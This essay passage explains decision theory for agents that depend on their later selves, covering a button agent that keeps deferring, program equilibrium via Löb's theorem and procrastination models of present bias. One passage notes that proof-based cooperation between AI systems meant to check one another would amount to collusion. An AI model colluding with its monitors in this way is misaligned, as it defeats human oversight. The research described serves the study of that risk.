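Another of their theorems is more useful for the button. Suppose that a fast program lists a series of programs, none of which ever stops. A logical inductor may be unable to rule out that they stop eventually. But for any time limit that a computer can calculate, the probability it gives on day n that the nth program will stop within that limit falls towards zero as n grows.

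Suppose the nth program runs the selves after day n, one after another, until one of them presses the button. If the selves stopped pressing for good, later programs would never stop, so the agent's probability for a press within the next hundred days would fall towards zero. So if the agent waits only when it gives at least 99% probability to a press within the next hundred days, it can't wait forever, and it will press the button again and again as long as the button stays available.

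A press with no deadline has no such guarantee. Unless the agent's theory proves that nobody will press, the probability that someone eventually will stays above zero even in the limit. Trusting later beliefs doesn't correct the mistake either. If tomorrow's self will be confident that someone will press, today's self has a reason to be confident too, and in the original argument this step led every self to wait.

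### Trust in later acts

A later self with accurate beliefs may still not act as the earlier self would like. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method doesn't make decisions, and that it may produce poor beliefs about what would follow from acts the agent doesn't take. An agent needs accurate beliefs about those consequences to choose well.

An agent can have accurate beliefs and keep the same goal throughout and still miss the best outcome, as an example from Demski and colleagues shows. An agent chooses twice between a red button and a green one. By the second round it has forgotten its first choice, but it always knows which round it is in. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If q is the probability that it chooses green in the other round, green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q), so red is better whenever q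 is below one third. If in each round the agent expects to choose red in the other, it will choose red both times. Its predictions will be correct, but it will get $5 instead of $10.

Demski and colleagues therefore define trust in terms of acts. An earlier self trusts a later one if, given the chance, it wouldn't change what the later one does. They ask when this holds under *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

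An agent that chooses its whole plan at once never has a reason to rewrite its own program, provided the results depend only on what it does and not on whether it rewrote itself along the way. For any plan that involves rewriting, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. But this agent has already settled every later act, so it isn't relying on a later self's judgement.

A similar result holds for an agent that makes one choice at a time. The agent doesn't need to know what its later self will choose, only that the later self will follow the same decision rule. The proof compares forcing the later self to take some act with leaving it free. Forcing the act can't be worth more than the best combination of a present act and a later one. If the agent expects its later self, left free, to do as well as this best combination, it gains nothing by forcing an act.

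The paper acknowledges that this last expectation is a strong assumption, and compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also assumes that the selves have no coordination problem like the one with the red and green buttons, and that each rewrite changes only one later choice.

The result doesn't rule out endless waiting. An agent that doesn't press the button, because it is certain that a later self will, is content with its later selves and sees no reason to change them. Demski and colleagues also doubt that an agent could learn whether a permanent change to itself is a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

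They would like to replace the ideal probabilities in their proofs with those of a logical inductor, but this is difficult. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so there is little reason to honour the commitments it would have made at the start. At any time, it also has probabilities for only finitely many statements, all of them shorter than a full description of its later beliefs.

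### Agents that learn to predict themselves

An agent might also learn from experience what it will do later. *AIXI*, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans its whole future. In 2023, Elliot Catt and others proposed *Self-AIXI*, which predicts its own later acts from its past ones instead of planning them. It picks the present act that leads to the best results if those predictions are right.

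To learn to predict itself, the agent must start by giving some probability to the way it actually behaves. This is hard to arrange because its behaviour depends on its predictions. The 2023 paper assumed this condition. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a version of the agent that satisfies it. They find it hard to justify assuming that separate agents share an oracle, but consider it sensible for one agent to use a single oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

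Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study related agents that each have a single model of themselves and the rest of the world. If the model initially gives some probability to the truth, its predictions eventually become accurate. Some of these agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. Under further assumptions, they eventually do as well as an agent that plans its whole future.

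The further assumptions matter because accurate predictions are guaranteed only for what actually happens, not for what would have followed from other choices. Suppose a project costs 1 today and pays 10 tomorrow if the agent's next self finishes it, and the agent thinks there is only a 5% chance that it will. Starting the project then seems to be worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so the agent doesn't start. As a result, it never learns that its next self would have finished the project and collected the 10. Planning two steps ahead would solve this example, but the agent could still fail to start a longer project for the same reason.

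This is the opposite of the mistake with the button, where the agent expects too much of its later selves. A possible remedy for *Self-AIXI* resembles the accidental presses. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that the agent act at random a small fraction of the time, and proves that it then comes close to the best possible results in the long run. Such an agent occasionally starts a project it did not expect to finish, and sees whether its later self finishes it.

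## Two programs that cooperate if they can prove the other will

An agent may never start a project because it doubts that its next self would finish it. Two players can get stuck in a similar way. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player either cooperates or defects. In the version from the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), cooperating gives the other player $3, and defecting gives the defector $1. Each player gets $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get $1 each. They would have received $3 each if both had cooperated.

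Suppose each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently found an equilibrium with mutual cooperation, in which both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. But one stray space in the code makes both programs defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other.

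A more flexible program would run the other program and copy what it does. But if both players submit such a program, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever acts. Their rules require only that both do the same thing, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy them.

### Cooperation by proof

*FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof in ordinary arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Since ordinary arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

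Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it seems that they might both defect instead. LaVictoire and colleagues give a proof that they cooperate, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

1. If arithmetic proves A, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
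2. If arithmetic proves B, the first program cooperates in the same way, so A is true.
3. If arithmetic proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so both are true.
4. The reasoning so far uses only the code of the two programs, so arithmetic can prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then 'A and B' is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each program therefore finds the proof it is searching for, and both cooperate. Neither has to wait for the other to finish before choosing.

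Mutual defection drops out because FairBot's rule refers to what is provable, not to what is true. If the rule were "cooperate if the other program will", both mutual cooperation and mutual defection would fit it, but with "provably will", only mutual cooperation does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) extended this to a class of programs that act on proofs about how their opponents act against them and against simpler programs. For any two programs in the class, exactly one pattern of acts fits both rules. An earlier approach, which tied each program's act directly to the other's, often left several patterns or none.

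Two FairBots don't need to have the same code. They cooperate even if their authors used different programming languages and, within limits, different theories.

### A small chance of cooperating outright

Programs that run each other can also cooperate if the chain of runs has a way to end. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice.

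Suppose both players submit this program, and the probability of cooperating outright is 0.05. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the expected length is 1/0.05 = 20 runs, and the chance that the chain never ends is zero. The last run cooperates outright, the run before it copies that act, and so on back to the start, so both programs are certain to cooperate. If each program cooperates with probability p, then p = 0.05 + 0.95p, and the only solution is p = 1. Without the outright cooperation, the equation would be p = p, which any probability satisfies.

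Oesterheld compares the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player who always defects against the program gets $1.15 on average, instead of the $3 from cooperating. The program also works against programs that are too complicated to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that the program and FairBot cooperate with each other.

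With three players, this method may never finish running. If each program runs both of the others 95% of the time, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the runs can multiply forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by letting the programs share a list of random numbers that determines in advance how deep the runs can go. Without a shared list, programs of this kind can't sustain every outcome that exact copies could. One difficulty is that two players may have to punish a third at the same time, but each sees a different simulation, so one may detect the third player's deviation when the other doesn't.

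### Why the same theorem fails the agent with the button

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it leads a self-trusting agent to never press its button. Both cases need a premise of the form "if S is provable, then S is true", but the premise comes from a different source in each.

S is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Their code makes them both cooperate if there is a proof of S, so if S can be proved, it is true.

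For the agent with the button, S is the statement that a later self will press it. A proof of S makes pressing now seem unnecessary, so if every self has such a proof, they all wait and S is false. The premise that S is true if it can be proved therefore doesn't follow from the agent's code, and the agent has to assume it as an axiom of trust.

A sound theory proves only true statements, so an agent that uses one will never find a proof if finding it would make the conclusion false. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program, *AntiBot*, that cooperates if it finds a proof that it will defect, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the conclusion would be false. So in a sound theory it finds no such proof, and it defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true, but AntiBot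 can't find a proof of it. Likewise, the agent that uses ordinary arithmetic presses the button because it finds no proof that a later self will.

### Two selves with one task

The theorem can also help one agent cooperate with itself over time. The forgetful agent from earlier gets $10 for choosing a green button twice but only $5 for choosing a red one twice. If each self chooses green when it can prove that the other does, and otherwise chooses red, the two selves are in the same position as two FairBots. Both therefore choose green, and the agent gets $10.

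If the second self could remember the first choice, the theorem would be unnecessary. The agent could adopt the rule "choose green the second time if I chose green the first time", and the first self could rely on it by ordinary backward induction. The theorem is useful when each self's choice depends on the other's and neither can see the other's choice before making its own.

The same argument works for a task without end. Suppose an agent looks after a ceremonial flame that is supposed to burn forever, and tending it today is wasted effort if nobody tends it tomorrow. The agent's rule is to tend the flame if it can prove that tomorrow's self will, and otherwise to let the flame go out. If there is a proof in arithmetic that every self tends the flame, then each day's self can prove that the next day's self will, so every self does tend it. This conditional can itself be proved in arithmetic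 from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that every self tends the flame.

There is still no base case. Under the rule "do what you will do tomorrow", the agent could tend the flame forever or neglect it forever, but requiring a proof rules out neglect.

### Small changes to the rule

The result depends heavily on how the rule is written. If the agent instead tends the flame *unless* it can prove that tomorrow's self will neglect it, the same argument shows that every self neglects the flame, even though this rule sounds more committed. A proof of neglect would lead the agent to neglect the flame, just as a proof of care would lead it to tend the flame under the earlier rule.

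The same thing happens with programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect. Two of them defect against each other, even though each looks more generous than FairBot. The theorem applies to defection just as it does to cooperation, so both programs take whichever act they look for a proof of.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled the open question of what happens when FairBot meets the generous program. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. The swap also turns every proof in their proof system into a valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and the generous program cooperates. They checked this and their other results in the proof-checking language Lean.

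The effect of a rule can be hard to predict. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell discussed a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect", and otherwise cooperates. They mistakenly stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given enough time to search, it defects against everyone. If the conditional can be proved, the program defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true. By Löb's theorem, the conditional can therefore be proved.

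An agent could apply a similar rule to its own future, abandoning a project whenever it can prove "if I start, my later self won't finish". It would then abandon every project, however reliable its later self is.

### Searches that have to stop

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that check every proof up to some length still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. The theorem guarantees that a high enough limit exists but doesn't give its value.

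It is harder to rely on a search that *fails*. When a program finds no proof up to a certain length, proving that the search fails may take a longer proof. AntiBot, for example, defects because its search fails. A short proof that the search fails would also be a short proof that AntiBot defects, which is what AntiBot was looking for. How much longer such proofs have to be in general is an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues leave the results of some pairings undecided because of it.

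The button case also differs because an agent that leaves the button to tomorrow's self has to prove that tomorrow's search will fail, whereas each FairBot has to prove only that the other's search succeeds.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would get a dollar more by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a flaw. They compare the always-cooperating program to a cold virus, which nobody feels they owe anything for not making them sicker. Their *PrudentBot* cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. To prove the second condition about FairBot, it has to show that FairBot's search for a proof fails, which requires the extra axiom that arithmetic is consistent. Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting the always-cooperating program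 is right. In the interview, he suggests that another player might submit such a program at random as a test, alongside programs that cooperate only with those that pass.

### Choosing the programs

Nothing forces the players to submit FairBot. If both submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Other equilibria are lopsided. In the interview, Oesterheld describes one in which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player goes along with this because the second player's program would otherwise always defect. With the payoffs above, the first player gets $1.80 on average and the second gets $3.40.

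Mutual defection is a fairly weak equilibrium, though, because a player facing a constant defector loses nothing by submitting FairBot instead. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones spread. Either all or about 96% of the populations ended in full cooperation, depending on the answer to the open problem about failed searches.

Cooperating this way is easier for a single agent, because it writes the rules for both its earlier and later selves and doesn't need someone else to pick a matching program.

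Players who can't read each other's code in full may still be able to cooperate. In a second set of simulations, each program had only a probability for each possible opponent. In one case, programs required 80% confidence before cooperating and received signals about how opponents behave. Every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but every simulated population cooperated when they removed 48%. The paper is about AI systems that are supposed to check one another, and such cooperation between them would be collusion.

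LaVictoire and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Agents rarely have perfectly reliable access to each other's code, and the proofs may take far too long to find. It is more realistic to assume that an agent can access its own code, but the proofs may still take too long.

### Preferences that depend on each other

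In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the acts depend on each other but the payoffs are fixed. *Dynamic Logic for Ungrounded Payoffs* (Cresto 2026) examines cases where the payoffs also depend on each other, with no base case. Two guests are bringing cheese and wine to a party, and each likes a combination exactly as much as the other does, because each defers to the other's taste. Nothing determines how much either of them likes brie with Chablis, so there is no table of payoffs and, strictly speaking, no game.

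Cresto's simplest examples involve "perfect lovers", who get a payoff of 1 if they believe their partner gets 1 and otherwise get 0, and "perfect haters", who get 1 if they believe their partner gets 0. If each player has two acts, there are four outcomes. When their beliefs are right, two lovers can both get 1 or both get 0 in each outcome, so 2⁴ = 16 payoff tables fit their preferences. Sixteen tables also fit two haters, because in each outcome either partner can get 1 while the other gets 0.

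No table fits a lover and a hater. The lover's payoff has to equal the hater's, and the hater's has to be the opposite of the lover's, which is a circle with an odd number of opposites. (If payoffs could take values in between, one half for each would fit.)

Two lovers can still have a definite game if they happen to settle on the same table. Cresto treats this as a coordination game that comes before the actual one, and if the lovers fail to coordinate, they have no game to play.

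## The unpleasant task with no last day

The selves in the button problem all want the same thing, and none of them minds pressing, but people's selves often disagree, especially about which of them should do something unpleasant. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but on 1 April most people would put the work off until the 15th.

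This is *present bias*, giving more weight to costs and benefits felt now than to any felt later. In the simplest model, a person counts present costs in full and multiplies every later cost by the same fraction. If the fraction is one half, the two options count as 3.5 and 4 hours in February, so the person prefers the earlier date. On 1 April, the earlier option counts as 7 hours and the later one as 4, so the person waits.

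Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced such reversals to weighting events by how far away they are. He showed that people will keep to their plans in general only if they discount the future at a constant rate, because then the relative importance of any two dates never changes. With any other pattern of weights, today's best plan may not be the best one tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected happens.

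A present-biased person's choice today depends on how she expects her later selves to choose. A *naive* person expects them to be unbiased, and so to do what she now wants. A *sophisticated* person predicts them correctly. In a lecture, Laibson (2018) had a sophisticated smoker say, "I won't quit smoking next week, though I wish I would." The naive smoker has failed to quit for years but is sure she will quit next week.

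### Four Saturdays

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss a film that day. The films get better every week, so the loss from missing one is 3 on the first Saturday, then 5, 8 and 13. The report's benefit comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they choose, so only the losses matter. On any given Saturday, the person gives a future loss half the weight of a loss that day.

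An unbiased person writes the report on the first Saturday, when it costs 3. A sophisticated person reasons backwards from the last:

- On day 4 she has to write it.
- On day 3, writing it costs 8, and leaving it to day 4 counts as 13/2 = 6.5. She waits.
- On day 2, she knows that if she waits, she won't write it until day 4, which again counts as 6.5. Writing it now costs 5, so she writes it.
- On day 1, leaving it to day 2 counts as 5/2 = 2.5, and writing it now costs 3. She waits.

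She therefore writes the report on the second Saturday. The naive person also waits on the first Saturday, because she expects to write it on the second. But on the second Saturday she compares a cost of 5 with 8/2 = 4 and waits again, and on the third she compares 8 with 13/2 = 6.5 and waits again. She writes it on the fourth Saturday and misses the best film.

Naivety can be expensive even when the bias is slight. Suppose later costs count 90% and the cost of a task rises by 10% a day. Doing it tomorrow then counts as 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of doing it today, so the naive person always waits. After thirty days the task costs 17 times as much. (Sophistication isn't always better, though. With a free ticket to one of the four films, a sophisticated person sees the worst one, because she foresees that her later selves wouldn't hold out for the best.)

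A person can also be partly naive, expecting her later selves to be biased but less so than they are. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, works out what happens with the report. If she expects later selves to count future costs at 0.62 instead of 0.5, she predicts that she would skip day 2 and write the report on day 3. On day 1, the cost of writing it on day 3 counts as 8/2 = 4, so she writes it on day 1, which is the best day and the one an unbiased person would choose. If she expects 0.65, she predicts that she would write it on day 2, so she waits, and she keeps waiting until day 4, the worst day.

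### The same task every day

Now there is no last day. The task causes the person 10 units of discomfort whenever she does it, and each day of delay causes another 3, which she feels the next day. She still gives later discomfort half the weight of discomfort today.

| Wait | Total cost | How it counts today |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| 1 day | 13 | 6.5 |
| 2 days | 16 | 8 |
| 3 days | 19 | 9.5 |
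| 4 days | 22 | 11 |

An unbiased person does the task at once, since 10 is less than 13. The naive person expects to reason this way tomorrow, so she compares 10 with 6.5 and waits. She makes the same comparison every day and never does the task. Like the agent that trusts its later selves' proofs about the button, she keeps relying on a later self to act. After a year, she has lost 1,095, when doing the task on the first day would have lost her 10.

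The sophisticated person would rather wait up to three days than act now, but she would rather act now than wait four. She therefore acts today unless she will act on one of the next three days. Each day's choice depends on only the next three, so at least one consistent pattern must exist.

Suppose a pattern has her acting on day 1. Then she can't act on days 2, 3 or 4, because otherwise she would have waited on day 1. But on day 2 she waits only if she will act by day 5, so she must act on day 5. The same reasoning applies from day 5, so she acts on every fourth day. There are four such patterns, with the first act on day 1, 2, 3 or 4. A pattern in which she never acts is impossible, because a self that expected no later act would act at once. As with the parcel, the later days in a pattern matter only if the task is still undone.

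O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, found these cycles for endless tasks in general. They proved that for any degree of naivety, however small, there is some task that the person will put off forever. In this example, it is enough for her to expect her later selves to count future costs at 0.53 instead of 0.5. A three-day wait would then count for them as 19 × 0.53 = 10.07, slightly more than 10, so she expects them to act every third day. Since she is willing to wait three days, she waits today, and every day after that.

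Having more options can make a naive person do less. Suppose a quick repair costs 2 and saves 3 a day. Leaving it until tomorrow counts as (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so she does it today. Then suppose she learns of a thorough repair that costs 10 and saves 4 a day for years. She can do only one, and the thorough repair is worth more in the long run. But leaving it until tomorrow counts as (10 + 4)/2 = 7, which is less than 10, so each day she plans to do it tomorrow, and she never does either repair. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that this is one reason people put off investing their retirement savings, a decision with high stakes and many options.

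### Leaving it to chance

The sophisticated person has another way to be consistent, which is for each self to act with some probability p. If today's self waits, the task will take another 1/p days on average, so waiting counts as half of 10 + 3/p. She is willing to leave her own act to chance only if acting and waiting look equally good to her:

10 = ½(10 + 3/p)

This gives p = 0.3. The chance that the task is still undone after ten days is then 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

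O'Donoghue and Rabin conjectured that a sophisticated person has only one pattern of this kind, but this task allows others. For example, she could wait on every odd day and act with probability 0.6 on every even day. While the task is undone, its expected remaining cost is 14 on an even day and 17 on an odd day. On an odd day, waiting counts as (3 + 14)/2 = 8.5, which is less than the 10 for acting, so she waits. On an even day, waiting counts as (3 + 17)/2 = 10, the same as acting, so she may do either. The pattern produces these expected costs, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (3 + 17) = 14 on even days and 3 + 14 = 17 on odd days.

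### A deadline in the distance

A deadline removes all but one of these patterns. If the person has to do the task by day 100, she does it that day if it is still undone. On days 97, 98 and 99 she waits, because day 100 is at most three days away. On day 96 she would have to wait four days, so she acts. The same reasoning repeats every four days back to day 4, so she does the task on day 4.

| Last day | Day on which she does the task | Total cost |
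|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 19 |
| 101 | 1 | 10 |
| 102 | 2 | 13 |
| 103 | 3 | 16 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin set aside the patterns that involve chance, partly because no long but finite series of days would produce them. That seems a fair reason to prefer the four regular patterns, but it doesn't help us choose among them, because the answer keeps cycling through the same four days as the deadline moves further away.

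### Predictions that would all come true

A person can therefore know her own preferences exactly, predict her later selves without error, and still be unable to work out what she will do. If she predicts that she would do the task tomorrow, she waits today and does it tomorrow. If she makes the more pessimistic prediction that she wouldn't do it until day 5, she does it today. Either prediction would be right if she held it.

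Strotz proposed that someone who can't bind her later selves should choose "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". For today's self, the best of the four patterns is the one that starts tomorrow, which counts as 6.5. But if tomorrow's self applies the same test afresh, she will pick the pattern that starts on day 3, and the next self the one that starts on day 4. The task never gets done, although each self chose a pattern that would have been consistent if the others had kept to it. Sarver describes the same failure for a person who will tolerate only one day's delay and whose predictions alternate between two patterns.

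O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude this by requiring that a person's prediction for any given day not change as that day approaches. This is reasonable, since a sophisticated person would notice that her predictions keep failing. But her preferences give her no reason to favour yesterday's pattern over a new one, so something else has to keep her to it, such as a habit or a note in a diary.

Strotz thought it better to bind one's later selves where possible. The person could agree to pay a penalty if she hasn't done the task by tomorrow night, which turns tomorrow's choice into a base case. If she would otherwise do the task today at a cost of 10, being sure of doing it tomorrow is worth up to 3.5 to her. A naive person would pay nothing for this commitment, because she expects to do the task tomorrow anyway. Strotz had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have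 used the interest. He thought uncertainty about their future wants and opportunities kept people from binding themselves more often.

Uncertainty about the task can also remove the problem. According to Sarver, a 2009 paper by Carroll and others studied an endless task with some uncertainty and found that people act whenever the situation passes a fixed threshold. Suppose the cost is no longer always 10 but is equally likely each morning to be anything from 0 to 20. Let V be the total cost, at full weight, that the person expects before she sees the day's cost. She acts if the day's cost is at most c, where c = ½(3 + V). She therefore acts with probability c/20, at an average cost of c/2, and otherwise faces an expected cost of 3 + V, which equals 2c:

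V = (c/20)(c/2) + (1 − c/20)(2c)

Since V is also 2c − 3, this gives c² = 40, so she acts whenever the cost is below about 6.3. No other pattern is consistent, because if her expected cost for some day changed, the expected cost for the day before would change by at most 89% as much, and a distant day therefore has almost no influence on today. With a fixed cost, a small change in what she expects can switch her from waiting to acting, and the effect on earlier days doesn't shrink with distance.

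Saving money is a harder case, because the person has to choose an amount every year. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Krusell and Smith found a continuum of consistent patterns in a standard model of economic growth with present-biased savers.

### When no plan is consistent

Strotz's advice assumes that one of the plans the person would follow is best. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed that there may not be a best one, even when there is a last day. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives a four-day version of Peleg and Yaari's example in which later pleasures count half as much as present ones.

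On day 1 the person picks a number g between 0.4 and 0.8 and enjoys 1 − g. On day 2 she can take a steady option, which gives 0.4 that day and 1 on each of days 3 and 4. Or she can take a risky option, which gives 1 that day and lets her choose on day 3 between g at once and 1 on day 4.

On day 3 she would take g if it is above 0.5 and wait if it is below 0.5, because a pleasure of 1 on the next day counts as only 0.5. On day 2 the steady option is worth 0.4 + ½(2) = 1.4. The risky option is worth 1.5 if she will wait on day 3. If she won't wait, it is worth 1 + g/2, which is at most 1.4. So she takes the steady option when g is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the risky one when g is below 0.5.

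On day 1 she has no best choice of g. She wants her next self to take the steady option, which counts as 1.2 for her, while the risky one with waiting counts as 1. To get it she needs g to be above 0.5, but a larger g leaves her less to enjoy today. There is no smallest number above 0.5, so she could always do better by picking one closer to it, such as 0.501 instead of 0.51. Picking exactly 0.5 doesn't work, because it makes her indifferent on day 3, and Gul and Pesendorfer's definition settles such ties in favour of the day before. She would then wait on day 3 and take the risky option on day 2.

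The failure comes from the unlimited choice of numbers. If g had to be a multiple of 0.01, she would pick 0.51. Peleg and Yaari's remedy was to let later selves consider the options that earlier selves had, so that her day 3 self could break a tie the way her day 1 self needs. Gul and Pesendorfer object that a person who plans this way often changes her behaviour abruptly when her circumstances change slightly.

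Caplin and Leahy (2006), in *The recursive approach to time inconsistency*, proved that a best plan of Strotz's kind exists for a class of problems with a last day. For savings, Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022), in *Time Consistent Policies and Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, survey conditions under which a consistent pattern exists with no last day. They warn that the method that works for three periods can fail with four, because the second self may have two equally good choices and a tiny change in what the first self saves can make that self switch between them. Even when consistent patterns exist, there may be no best one.

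### Willpower as self-prediction

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people overcome temptation by treating today's choice as a sign of what they will do later. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker a pleasure of 6 when she smokes it and does harm of 10 later, and she gives future pleasure and harm half weight. Today's cigarette is then worth 6 − 10/2 = 1 to her, so on its own it is tempting. Tomorrow's is worth (6 − 10)/2 = −2, because both its pleasure and its harm are in the future. If she expects to smoke tomorrow if and only if she smokes today, smoking today is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so she abstains.

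In Ainslie's account, abstaining today makes her more confident that she will abstain tomorrow, which gives her more to lose by smoking. A lapse lowers her confidence and so weakens her reason to hold out. If she looks only one day ahead, she abstains when smoking today would raise the chance of smoking tomorrow by more than 50 percentage points. If she is sure that she will smoke tomorrow whatever she does, she smokes today, and her prediction comes true. So she too could believe any of several predictions and have it come true, and a single lapse can move her from one to another.

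This kind of willpower depends on having no known last day. On a known last day, she would have no future abstinence to protect, so she would smoke. If she foresaw this, a cigarette the day before would not change her later choice, so she would smoke that day too, and so on back to today. A deadline eventually gets a naive person to do the unpleasant task, but here it removes the reason to resist.

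It is less clear why today's choice should affect tomorrow's, since tomorrow's cigarette will offer the same pleasure and harm whether or not she smokes today. The best answer seems to be that she doesn't fully know how strong her bias is and learns about it from what she does. In that case, Ainslie's account fits only people who fall between the naive person, who is sure that she will behave well, and the perfectly sophisticated one, who has nothing to learn. That is probably most people.

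### Putting off self-knowledge

Someone who has planned every day for eight months to do a task the next day has plenty of evidence about her own behavior. O'Donoghue and Rabin conjecture that people learn from such evidence, but slowly, and that they don't carry the lesson over from one task to the next.

In *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, Christensen and Murooka (2019) suggest that people may also put off learning about their own self-control. In their model, a person doesn't know whether her later selves will be biased. She can find out for certain, but this takes a day, and she can't do the task that day. A biased person who thinks she is probably unbiased may keep planning to find out tomorrow and never do so.

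This can happen even if finding out takes no effort, but only when the weights keep falling unevenly after the first day. Suppose unpleasantness today, tomorrow and the day after has weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If the person finds out about herself today, she expects to do the task tomorrow, when an unpleasantness of 10 counts as 5. If she finds out tomorrow, she expects to do it the day after, when it counts as 3.3. She therefore puts off finding out if a day's delay does little harm. In the simple model of present bias, tomorrow and the day after have the same weight, so she gains nothing by waiting and finds out at once.

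Christensen and Murooka contrast this with Ali's 2011 result that people who update their beliefs automatically and can bind themselves flexibly eventually learn exactly how biased they are. Much therefore depends on whether people learn automatically or have to decide to learn. Christensen and Murooka assume that a person draws no conclusions from her own delays until she chooses to think about them. That may be true for a week or two, but it is harder to believe of someone who has had a box of clothes by the door for eight months.

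## Waiting for a better moment that never comes

A present-biased person keeps putting off a task although each delay makes things worse. Even an agent without this bias can wait forever if each delay makes things better. Suppose an agent that doesn't mind waiting has a button that works only once. If the agent presses it on day t, it gets t units. Pressing on day 1 gives 1 unit, pressing on day 100 gives 100, and never pressing gives nothing.

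There is no best day to press, because waiting another day always increases the reward by one. An agent that only compares pressing today with pressing tomorrow therefore waits every day and gets nothing.

An agent that tries to predict its later selves runs into a different problem. If a later self would press, waiting is worth more than pressing today, so the agent should wait. If no later self would press, waiting is worth nothing, so it should press. The agent should therefore press exactly when no later self will, but no endless sequence of choices can follow that rule every day. Choosing at random doesn't help. Tomorrow's self can get t + 1 by pressing, so if it chooses well, waiting is worth at least t + 1 and today's self should wait with certainty. The same reasoning applies every day, so no self ever presses, and waiting is worth nothing after all.

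The reward doesn't have to grow without limit. If pressing on day t gives a reward of 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, the reward never reaches 1, but pressing a day later always gives more, so the same argument applies.

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock gave the example of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Whenever the owner of a bottle drinks it, waiting longer would have been better, but never drinking it wastes the wine. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne give a more realistic variant in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), where trustees must decide when to close a charitable trust. If the trust's money grows faster than the cost of helping people, the trustees could always help more people by waiting another year, but if they always wait, they help nobody.

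### One day in Hell for two in Heaven

In a case that Arntzenius and colleagues call "Trumped", Donald has just arrived in Purgatory, where he will stay forever unless he accepts a deal from God. If he spends the next day in Hell, he can spend the following two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. The next evening, as he is leaving Hell, God offers him two additional days in Heaven if he spends one more day in Hell. He accepts for the same reason, and does so again every evening.

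If Donald stopped after ten days in Hell, he would then get twenty days in Heaven, a net gain of ten days. Each further deal would add one more day to that gain. But he never stops, so he spends eternity in Hell.

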